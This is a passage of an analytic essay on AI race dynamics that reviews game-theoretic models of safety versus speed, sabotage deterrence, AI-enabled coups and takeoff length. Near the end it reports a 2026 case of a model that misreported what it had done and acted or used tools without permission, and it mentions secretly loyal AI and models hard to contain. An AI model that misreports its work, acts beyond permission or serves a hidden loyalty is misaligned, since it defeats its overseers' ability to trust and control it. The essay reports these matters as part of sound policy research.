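In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning the race would bring dominance. They imagine AI improving through a series of levels, with no single level that gives control over everyone below it. To dominate, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. With a three-month lead, it would have to gain a level every six days. That is hard to imagine at today's pace, but possible in a very fast takeoff.

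They also point out that followers can steal the leader's model. On a scale of five security levels, where the fifth can withstand the best-resourced state attackers, AI companies are generally thought to be at two or three. Reaching four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. But a stolen model is only as good as the leader's was on the day of the theft, so a follower would have to steal repeatedly to keep up during a fast takeoff.

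Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that an intelligence explosion would create a large gap anyway. They answer that the leader might lose control of its AI and so have no advantage to exploit. This is a good reason for the leader to expect less from winning, but it shouldn't reassure the losers, because an AI out of control would threaten them too. Overall, they modestly lower the value of racing alone, from 4 to 3 on their scale, the same value they give to a world in which neither side races.

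Rivals could also try to stop the leader before it can overpower them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the options in order of severity, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip factories. States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before, as the Allies did to Nazi Germany's and the United States and Israel later did to Iran's with cyberattacks.

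The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing and damage it badly enough to matter. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China can carry it out without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic but expect it to work only for a while, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, the easiest targets. If projects also become secure against hackers and spies, only missiles will remain, and a state might fire them at the wrong building. Covert sabotage has a different weakness. The political scientist Karl Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a victim who cannot identify the attacker cannot threaten to retaliate.

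A short takeoff makes all of this harder because rivals have less time to notice and act. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the second half of the climb takes about three months. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence would have to detect the change, agree on what it meant, choose a target and strike within that time. If it acted earlier, it might attack a project that was no threat. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who believed that the first state to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. The US government could carry out that response only by bypassing its usual procedures.

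Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, thinks speed could make the world safer. In her view, the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals have, and a faster, more open race would shorten it. Her argument depends more on openness than on speed, because a fast takeoff in secret would leave rivals just as uncertain and give them less time to find out.

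Desperate states may also take risks that look irrational from outside. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments might accept the danger of nuclear war if they thought the leading state would use its AI to end their country's existence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that states losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Fear of a decisive advantage can therefore cause a war even if no state would ever have gained one.

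### Political control at home and abroad

A leading state that defeated a rival would still have to govern it, and conquerors have always needed local soldiers, police and officials to do so. AI could replace many of them. The leading state could also use AI to weaken a rival without a war, by spreading propaganda that makes its citizens distrust one another. Fearon thinks AI will make such campaigns more effective, but he expects individuals and small groups to run them too, so the leading state's own society would also be vulnerable.

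The same technology could help a small group seize power in the leading state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Fearon cites. The people they think might attempt it include heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Any of them might command AI systems that are loyal to one person, perhaps secretly, and those systems might control robots and drones. Soldiers can resist an ordinary coup by refusing to fire, and civil servants by staying at home, but a group whose AI did both jobs would not need their consent.

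Kokotajlo had already suggested that a company could capture a government instead of fighting it, and Davidson's figures show why that might be easier. To outgrow the world by itself, a company that started with $1 trillion of factories and machines would have to overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. If it had nine months before rivals caught up, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson thought this probably wouldn't happen immediately after human-level AI. A group that took over a large country would start with that country's whole economy, and it could block the exports that help others catch up.

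Whether a coup is possible depends heavily on who has access to the best AI. In a long takeoff, courts, legislators, the armed forces and competing companies would have systems nearly as good as the plotters'. They would also have time to inspect those systems for hidden loyalties. In a takeoff lasting months, only a few people inside one project might have access, and the public might not know the system existed. Citizens of the winning country could then lose more than citizens of a rival that still had nuclear weapons and its own government.

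### What would a losing state keep?

The answer depends on what each state had to begin with and how quickly the leader can turn software into physical power. The table compares a takeoff lasting a decade or more with one lasting less than two years, assuming people keep control of the AI in both.

| What is at stake | Long takeoff | Short takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Home territory | Nuclear states can update their deterrents. Others have time to find allies or arm themselves. | Nuclear states probably keep it at first. Others depend on the leader's restraint once it has built new weapons. |
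| Disputed territory and influence abroad | Losses are gradual, and the state may reverse some of them. | The state could lose both before it had adapted its forces. |
| Trade | The leader still needs foreign goods and factories. | The leader needs them at first, but perhaps not after it has built enough robots. |
| Copied technology | Copies arrive in time to raise growth. | Copies are soon out of date, unless progress levels off and the leader lets others catch up. |
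| Bargaining power | The state can trade access to chips, minerals or markets for a share of the gains. | Its power is greatest before takeoff and may fall within months. |
| Political independence | Institutions can adapt to propaganda and infiltration. | The leader may find weaknesses faster than the state can fix them. |
| A share of space | Several states can reach it and negotiate. | The leader may claim most of it first. |

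States that lose the race can improve their chances of withstanding the winner by preparing in advance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons rather than rely on developing AGI first. A state that has already protected its networks, dispersed its nuclear forces and secured its supplies has less to do during a short takeoff.

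Some models assume that the loser gets something. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the second country receives a positive payoff *B* because it can adopt the first one's technology. If the first country receives *A*, the winner's advantage is *W* = 1 − *B*/*A*. Assuming that *B* is positive is reasonable if the winner sells its AI abroad, but it rules out conquest.

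*W* also depends on what a state wants. In the example of a country growing by 300 percent a year, everyone else's share of world output falls from 75 to 10 percent in 2.4 years, yet their economies end up 7 percent larger. A government that cared only about its citizens' income would have lost nothing it already had, although it would have missed the leader's much larger gains. But if a government wanted to be able to resist the leader, it would have little left to do so with except its nuclear weapons.

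## Why does a larger advantage for the winner weaken safety?

A racer can put more effort into safety if it would keep most of what it values after losing. If it would lose everything, it has less reason to be careful, because finishing second would leave it with nothing however careful it had been. Armstrong and colleagues expressed this reasoning as a formula in their 2013 paper, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016.

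The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so adding a unit of safety hurts a team's chances as much as losing a unit of capability. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so a loser's expected payoff is (1 − *W*) times the winner's safety level, *s*.

### The follower's threat

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level slightly below *s* − 0.2. The follower's AI would then be safe with a probability of about *s* − 0.2, so winning is worth about that much to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *W*)*s*. The follower prefers to win if *s* − 0.2 is greater than (1 − *W*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > 0.2/*W*.

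The leader can therefore be as careful as 0.2/*W*. If it were any more careful, the follower would gain by undercutting it. The leader has no reason to be less careful, since it already wins. In general, the leader's safety is the lead divided by *W*, or 1 if the lead is larger than *W*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| *W* | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of catastrophe |
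|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

The leader always wins in this model, so the follower never causes a disaster. But the leader has to give up enough safety to stay ahead even if the follower cuts its own safety as far as it is willing to. When *W* is 1, the follower would take no precautions, so the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows without being overtaken.

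Doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving *W*. If the teams are exactly level, however, safety falls to zero for any *W* above zero. Each team could win for certain by being slightly less careful than the other, and even a small prize would justify the tiny extra risk.

The 80 percent figure also depends on setting *W* = 1, which here means that a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Few people would say that if the disaster were human extinction. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, whose first reaction to the fear that an atomic bomb might make the oceans explode was that it would be better to live under the Nazis than to take that chance.

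Roussel and colleagues allow for this by making a catastrophe worth −*C* instead of 0. The same comparison of winning with losing then gives a safety level of (1 + *C*) times the lead, divided by *W*. With a lead of 0.2 and *W* = 1, the risk is 60 percent if *C* = 1 and zero if *C* = 4. So a leader can be fully careful in a winner-take-all race if its rival fears a catastrophe enough.

### More teams and more information

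Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less about one another. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, the teams' capabilities are close, so cutting safety can easily change who wins.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *sW*. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n* with *n* teams. The gain and the added danger balance at *s* = μ/(*nW*). More teams therefore mean less safety, because each team's precautions are less likely to matter.

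The next table applies the paper's formulas to μ = 1.

| Teams | *W* | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and two teams that know they are close push each other to take less care. Whether private or public knowledge is worse depends on *W* and on how widely capabilities vary. With two teams, *W* = 1 and μ = 3, the risk is 15 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 30 percent if everything is public. Public knowledge is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, while private knowledge is dangerous only when every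 team is weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows.

Adding teams almost always increases the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, because with many teams at least one is probably strong enough to win without taking risks. At *W* = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and lowering *W* through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects.

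AI companies today are somewhere between the last two columns. Anyone can compare their public models, but each company knows less about what its rivals have held back.

### When luck also decides the winner

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, which is why safety collapses in a tie. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state's odds of winning are *e*<sup>*m* × *d*</sup>, where *d* is its lead over the other state in capability minus safety, and *m* measures decisiveness. At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the 2013 model, with the same formula for the leader's safety.

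The effect of *m* is easiest to see when two states know they are equally capable. If one state cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 times the cut, and the expected gain is that increase times *sW*. The state would have won half the time anyway, so its own risk of disaster also rises by half the cut. The gain and the added risk are equal at *s* = 2/(*mW*), or the state chooses full safety if that number is above 1.

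| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance of winning with safety 0.1 below the rival's | Risk at *W* = 1 | Risk at *W* = 0.5 | Risk at *W* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% | 80% | 50% |

Once luck matters, a smaller *W* makes even a tied race safer. The risk depends only on the product of *m* and *W*, so a race with *m* = 20 and *W* = 0.2 is as dangerous as one with *m* = 4 and *W* = 1. Gan's model of commercial competition has a similar property. A government could make racing safer by lowering either *m* or *W*.

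Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races, above about *m* = 6 in their main example. In less decisive races, public knowledge makes the race safer because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less hard.

Their historical evidence is suggestive. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had 4. Better information would probably have calmed that race, although building missiles quickly is not the same as skipping precautions.

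The atomic bomb is a closer parallel. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that effort would produce a bomb, and the work became faster and more secret. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

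But the Manhattan Project did not abandon safety. Before the first test, Compton said he would stop the project if calculations put the chance of destroying the Earth above about three in a million. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely, since an early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated. Even so, the project's leaders demanded a far lower risk than any of these models would predict for a desperate race between close rivals. They may have valued survival far more than victory, or they may have refused to trade one for the other at all.

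### Deploy now or wait?

Waiting can also be a precaution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a technology. At any point, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. If it waits long enough, it can deploy without risk, but its rival may deploy first.

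If the states are level and each has a 50 percent chance of being first to the risk-free version, waiting leaves a state *W*/2 worse off on average than certain victory would. If a weaker version has a 40 percent chance of ending the race at once, whether by victory or disaster, deploying it avoids 40 percent of that loss. A state whose rival is waiting will therefore accept a risk of disaster of up to 0.4 × *W*/2. This limit is 18 percent at *W* = 0.9, 10 percent at *W* = 0.5 and 4 percent at *W* = 0.2.

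In every case Stafford and colleagues tried, a higher *W* either raised the risk of disaster or left it unchanged. Nothing else in the model had such a consistent effect. The effect of a lead, for example, depends on how capable the follower is. A follower with no realistic chance of winning gives up. When *W* is high, the race is most dangerous if the follower is behind but could still win by deploying an immature version, because it may take that gamble. After catching up, it could get the same performance more safely.

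In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a tie is always the worst case for safety. A follower that catches up gains only speed, so the leader has to cut its own precautions. The later model's result differs because the follower also gains the knowledge to deploy safely. Which result applies to AI depends on whether a follower that copies a leader's methods also learns how to control the resulting system.

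Stafford and colleagues also show that better safety research can backfire. In an example with *W* = 0.3, the follower holds back if deploying its most powerful version carries a risk above about 17 percent, and the leader also waits if the risk is above about 20 percent. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would lead both to deploy immediately, making a disaster more likely overall. Further cuts in risk would then help, because neither state could become any more reckless. The problem is smaller when *W* is high, because the states are already deploying dangerous systems.

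### Does another competitor make things worse?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though building artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

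Suppose, for example, that winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, a catastrophe is worth −1 to everyone, and the race has a 60 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Even a firm certain to finish first would expect 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. One of five equal firms expects 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.52. But if it drops out and the others continue with the same risk, it expects −0.6, so it stays in. If all five stopped, each would get 0. Wioletta Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

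Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe only when the market is larger than the critical size. UChicago Harris explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, since firms can then spend more on safety as well as speed. Restricting every firm's computing power could therefore do harm in a small market.

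Mattias Polborn had reached a different conclusion about the number of players in his own paper a year earlier. In that paper's model, every player ends up with a usable technology, and the boldest player's choice determines the risk for everyone. The next table shows the risk when winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe.

| Chance that a player 10% stronger beats one rival | Risk with 2 players | Risk with 5 players |
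|---|---|---|
| 57% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 42% | 32% |

The prize is small in every case, yet two players accept a 42 percent risk when a slight advantage is almost certain to win. Adding players lowers the risk, because a player who cuts safety slightly is less likely to beat all the others but would still suffer fully from any catastrophe. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, which becomes less likely as more teams join.

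The effect of adding another AI company therefore depends partly on how many companies eventually run dangerous systems. Polborn's assumption is more realistic if takeoff is long and several companies deploy powerful AI, while the 2013 assumption is more realistic if the first company to finish shuts the others out. Neither assumption accounts for the disadvantage of splitting a fixed supply of chips and researchers, which produces the result in the 2026 paper.

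Reducing the winner's advantage would not remove all the pressure to race. In Gan's model, labs also race because each bears only part of the harm its speed causes. Labs that race create more risk than labs that follow a common rule. Competition for the prize explains about 65 percent of this extra risk when full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and 44 percent when it carries a 25 percent risk. These shares are averages over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, and they depend on Gan's illustrative numbers.

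### What if safety sells?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses the 2013 model and explicitly states the model's assumption that precautions slow a team down. This is often true, but some precautions also improve the product. For example, a business is more willing to let an AI agent manage its accounts if the agent follows instructions and reports its mistakes.

Suppose such benefits offset half of the disadvantage that safety causes a team in the race. The follower must then give up twice as much safety to overcome a given lead, so the leader can be twice as safe without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and *W* = 1, the risk falls from 80 to 60 percent. If customers offset 80 percent of the disadvantage, the leader can be completely safe.

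However, customers reward only the kinds of safety they can see. They will notice if an agent deletes their files, but they cannot easily tell whether its developer could stop it from escaping or helping someone build a weapon. They would also bear only a tiny part of the harm from a global catastrophe. Market demand is therefore likely to improve everyday reliability more than protection against the disasters in these models.

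### More than one dangerous AI

In the 2013 model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, losers also test and deploy systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's precautions matter too. If both states' precautions count equally and neither state knows any capabilities, each chooses 50% less safety at *W* = 1, and 25% less at *W* = 0.5, than it would if only the winner's precautions counted. Each state's own precautions protect it less because the other's carelessness can undo them.

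Having several winners can also improve safety, because a loser keeps more of the value when companies share the market, which makes *W* smaller. A race with several survivors is therefore safer than one with a single winner only if this effect outweighs the extra sources of danger. Those extra sources matter most if any one system could cause a global disaster.

### Harm that falls on only one racer

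A disaster in the 2013 model harms every team equally. Suppose instead that it harmed only the team that caused it, and that the loser received 1 − *W* whether or not a disaster occurred. The leader could then choose a safety level as high as 1 − *W* plus its lead without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and *W* = 0.4, the risk would be 20 percent instead of 50 percent. At *W* = 1, the risk would be 80 percent under either assumption, because the loser would get nothing whatever happened to the winner.

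Racers take risks with their own people. Stafford and colleagues cite the more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil while the US military rapidly modernised its aircraft during the Second World War. Their main results also hold when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it, although states then have no reason to rush to stop another state from causing one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a more dangerous situation, in which a catastrophe would harm a racer equally whether it or its rival deployed first. The harm then cancels out when the racer compares deploying first with letting its rival do so, and making the catastrophe worse deters nobody. This contradicts the earlier calculation, in which a larger *C* made the leader safer. In the 2013 model, the follower can reduce the danger by letting a more careful leader win,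 but a racer cannot reduce it by yielding to a rival it expects to be equally reckless. Liability that falls only on the racer responsible can still deter, because it does not cancel out.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind mass casualties less than democracies do. If so, an autocracy would cut more corners on safety, and a democracy would cut more corners when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

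### How companies behaved in 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes pushed ahead without permission or used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

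This is hard to reconcile with the 2013 model, in which close rivals take almost no precautions if winning brings any advantage. It also counts against the idea that a capable follower will gamble. OpenAI held back its most capable model even though Anthropic had by then overtaken it in revenue, which gave OpenAI a reason to release the model quickly.

The decision fits better with a race in which a short delay matters little. At the sensitivity Gan assumes, losing a month would lower a lab's chance of beating one equal rival from 50 to about 48 percent. OpenAI also had other new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and the Sol and Luna models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). And it kept developing AI, since Zeff reports that it planned to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

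Paying customers would also have noticed the model's faults, so even a company thinking only of its reputation might have shelved an agent that misreported its work. The episode therefore shows that OpenAI will give up a release when a model performs badly on safety tests, but it is little evidence of whether the company would accept a long delay to prevent a danger that customers couldn't see.

The evidence of cut corners mostly concerns these less visible precautions. The AI Futures Project saw inadequate security at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported that both had models that were hard to contain. Anthropic also made redactions to METR's study, partly to avoid helping competitors. This is a direct example of rivalry reducing what outsiders can check, though it doesn't show that the research itself was unsafe.

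None of this proves that a large *W* was the cause. Strong security is difficult and expensive even without rivals, and overconfidence might lead companies to build systems they struggle to control. All the leading companies faced roughly the same competition in 2026, so comparing them cannot show how they would have behaved if losing had been less damaging to them.

Their public statements fit the theory more closely. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders that September in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI released three models the same month. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may want industry-wide rules because they reduce the pressure to match rivals. A company could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still expect to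 lose if it slowed down alone. It could also call for restraint because doing so is good publicity and requires no sacrifice. The White House accord doesn't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't limit the speed of development and, as Gan points out, contains no penalties.

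## How does the length of takeoff change the effort put into safety?

Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race in which each team chooses its safety level once and time plays no part. Even if the prize and the dangers stayed the same, a short takeoff could weaken safety because the race would end sooner and teams would have less time to learn how to control more capable AI. Two later models of the race include time.

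### When the prize is near

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled two teams that work through a fixed number of development steps towards a prize worth 10,000. At each step, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost 1 and slow it down, or skips them. In the main example, a team that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast as one that takes them. Along the way, the teams also share a market worth 4 per step in proportion to their speeds. But skipping precautions can cause a setback that destroys everything the team has earned. The probability of a setback is *p* for a team that never takes precautions, and half of *p* for a team that skips them half the time.

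In this model, 100 virtual players race one another in pairs. Each tends to copy players who earn more rather than work out the best strategy, with occasional mistakes and experiments. Roughly, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the alternative when opponents are evenly split between the two.

When the prize is only 100 steps away, income from the market hardly matters. The table shows each team's expected payoff per step, as a multiple of the prize divided by the number of steps.

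| Team's own strategy | Against a careful team | Against a careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careless | 1.5 × (1 − *p*) | 0.75 × (1 − *p*) |

Two careful teams finish together and split the prize. A careless team beats a careful one and takes the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, hence the factor of 1.5. If *p* is 60 percent, a careless team gets 0.6 against a careful opponent and 0.3 against a careless one. A careful team gets 0.5 against a careful opponent and 0 against a careless one, so a team does better by being careless in both cases. Yet when both teams are careless, each gets only 0.3, less than the 0.5 each would get if both were careful.

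With two teams, caution spreads only if *p* is above 78 percent, although two careful teams do better than two careless ones whenever *p* is above 33 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, the teams copy each other's carelessness and both end up worse off. With five teams, the 78 percent threshold rises to 94 percent, because a single careless team is enough to beat all the careful ones.

The 33 percent limit depends on counting earnings per step, which rewards teams for finishing early. If only total earnings mattered, two careful teams would do better than two careless ones at any level of risk, but carelessness would still spread whenever *p* was below 67 percent. Counting earnings per step therefore makes racing look less harmful than it would be if the prize could be won only once.

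### When the prize is distant

If the prize is a million steps away, it is worth only 0.01 per step, and the market matters much more. Before any setback, two careful teams earn 1 each per step, and two careless teams earn 2 each. When a careless team faces a careful one, the careless team earns 2.4 and the careful team 0.6. The strategy of always being careful still spreads only if *p* is above 64 percent.

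Han and colleagues also include reciprocators, which take precautions at the first step and then copy their opponent's last move. Two reciprocators racing each other stay careful throughout. Against a careless team, a reciprocator falls slightly behind at the first step and then matches its opponent's speed. That early loss is trivial in a race of a million steps, but in a race of 100 steps the careless team stays just ahead until the end and wins the whole prize. Reciprocity therefore does not improve safety when the prize is near.

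In the distant race, a reciprocator earns 1 per step against another reciprocator and about 2 against a careless team. A careless team earns 2 × (1 − *p*) against either type of team. Reciprocity spreads if *p* is above 25 percent, a much lower threshold than the one for unconditional caution.

Outside monitoring also works better when the prize is distant. If customers discover half of all careless steps and refuse to buy the resulting products, unconditional caution spreads at any level of risk in the distant race. The same monitoring makes almost no difference in the near race, because the lost sales are small compared with the prize of 10,000.

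The distance to the prize also affects the winner's advantage, *W*. When a careless team safely beats a careful one, *W* is above 0.99 in the 100-step race and about 0.75 in the million-step race. If the loser is a reciprocator, *W* is close to zero in the longer race because the loser earns almost as much along the way as the winner does.

### When caution costs more than it saves

In the distant race, precautions take half of a careful team's income when both teams are careful. Two careless teams therefore earn more than two careful ones if *p* is below 50 percent. At 40 percent, for example, careless teams earn 1.2 each after allowing for setbacks, and careful teams earn 1. If *p* is between 25 and 50 percent, reciprocity can keep both teams careful even though they would earn more if both were careless. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should encourage risk-taking in such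 cases.

This advice is based only on the racers' earnings, so it does not apply to a disaster that would harm everyone else. The range from 25 to 50 percent also depends on an odd assumption in the payoffs, that a reciprocator facing a careless team escapes the setback even though it is careless at every step after the first. In a variant where the setback takes everything from both teams, reciprocity spreads only if *p* is above 50 percent, the same threshold above which caution starts to raise the teams' earnings.

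Whether a race is "near" or "distant" depends on the size of the prize relative to the income along the way, as well as on the time left. With these numbers, a prize 2,500 steps away is worth as much per step as the market. A company with sales of $80 billion a year is clearly in a near race if it expects to win trillions of dollars within 18 months. Even a ten-year race could count as near if the prize were large enough.

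Beliefs about how far away human-level AI is may matter as much as the actual distance. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) warned in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, an earlier version of the same work, that advertising human-level AI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions.

It is questionable to assume that companies in a takeoff would imitate whichever strategies succeed. Players need many races to see which strategies those are, but a takeoff may happen only once and involve a handful of companies. Safety also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found that players were less careless in both near and distant races when a few had many rivals and most had few. Arranging players on a grid, where each had the same few rivals, made almost no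 difference. The leading AI companies all compete with one another, so they probably benefit little from the effect of uneven rivalry.

### How delay makes AI safer

In Han and colleagues' model, careful teams learn nothing by going slowly, whereas in Gan's model, learning is the main reason to slow down. Each of Gan's three labs chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research throughout the takeoff. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

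Cutting capability research delays a lab less than proportionally. A lab that halves the share of its compute spent on this research, from 50 to 25 percent, finishes in 22 months instead of 18. Its total compute doubles every six months, so the research it postpones runs on more chips. Quadrupling the compute spent on research also only doubles its pace, so halving that compute slows research by less than half.

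The danger comes from operating capable models and from training stronger ones. The danger from operating a model grows with every month the lab has it, while the danger from training grows with every gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the stronger model's properties. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both, and a year of it cuts the danger from every later model by 64 percent. If the labs use half of their compute for capability research, they face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe during the takeoff, with three-quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months.

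An extra month therefore lets the labs learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also means they operate dangerous models for longer. Gan calls the net benefit the "value of a month", *V*, and measures it as the fall in cumulative hazard, *H*, where the risk of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A risk of 75 percent corresponds to *H* = 1.39. At that speed, another month of learning lowers *H* by 0.108, while the longer exposure raises it by 0.026, so *V* is 0.083, or 8.3 percent (the figures are rounded). If all three labs took a month longer, the risk would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

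### When does a lab stop speeding up?

A lab weighs the safety it gains from a month's delay against what it loses by delaying. Suppose each surviving lab is worth 1, and the winner also gets a prize worth 3. With three equal labs, each expects a payoff of 1 + 3/3 = 2.

If one lab takes a month longer, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent when κ, the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates, is 0.075. This lowers the lab's expected payoff by 0.05, or 2.5 percent. The lab loses another 0.25 percent because it values later money less, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

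On the other side, the lab's own models cause only a third of the industry's danger, so its delay reduces the total hazard by *V*/3. The lab breaks even when *V*/3 = 2.75 percent, or *V* = 8.25 percent. With *n* labs, a monthly discount rate *r* and a prize that makes up a fraction *q* of the industry's value, the condition is

*V* = *nr* + (*n* − 1)*κq*.

Here *n* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent and *q* = 0.5. While *V* is below the right-hand side, a lab gains by moving compute from customers to capability research. As all the labs speed up, they reach dangerous levels of capability with less safety knowledge, so another month becomes more valuable and *V* rises. The labs stop moving compute when the two sides are equal or when they have none left to move.

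The next table shows how the result depends on κ.

| κ | Effect of a year's lead on the odds against one rival | Capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 0.0375 | Multiplied by 1.6 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 0.075 | Multiplied by 2.5 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.15 | Multiplied by 6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

At κ = 0, the labs do almost no capability research because going faster cannot help them win. Doubling κ from 0.075 has a much smaller effect on risk than halving it, because the labs soon reach the 95 percent ceiling. They would stay at that ceiling even if κ were large enough to guarantee the first to arrive a win. Unlike tied teams in the 2013 model, the labs cannot give up their precautions, because their safety budget is fixed.

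The number of labs matters as well. With two labs instead of three and the same κ of 0.075, each spends 11 percent of its compute on capability research and the risk is 53 percent. With four or five, each spends 95 percent and the risk is 81 percent.

### Shorter and longer takeoffs

Gan repeats the calculation for takeoffs that would last between 9 and 36 months if every lab spent half its compute on capability research. κ stays at 0.075 in the third and fourth columns and is inversely proportional to the length of takeoff in the last column.

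| Takeoff at 50% research | Time the labs actually take | Research share, κ = 0.075 | Risk, κ = 0.075 | Risk if κ is higher in shorter takeoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 months | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| 12 months | 9.4 months | 95% | 79% | 79% |
| 18 months | 18 months | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 24 months | 26 months | 37% | 70% | about 60% |
| 36 months | 39 months | 33% | 66% | about 45% |

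In the second column, where the sensitivity κ is 0.075, labs speed up a takeoff that is already short and slow down a long one. The risk is 11 percentage points higher with the shortest takeoff than with the longest, which is a modest difference compared with the effect of changing κ.

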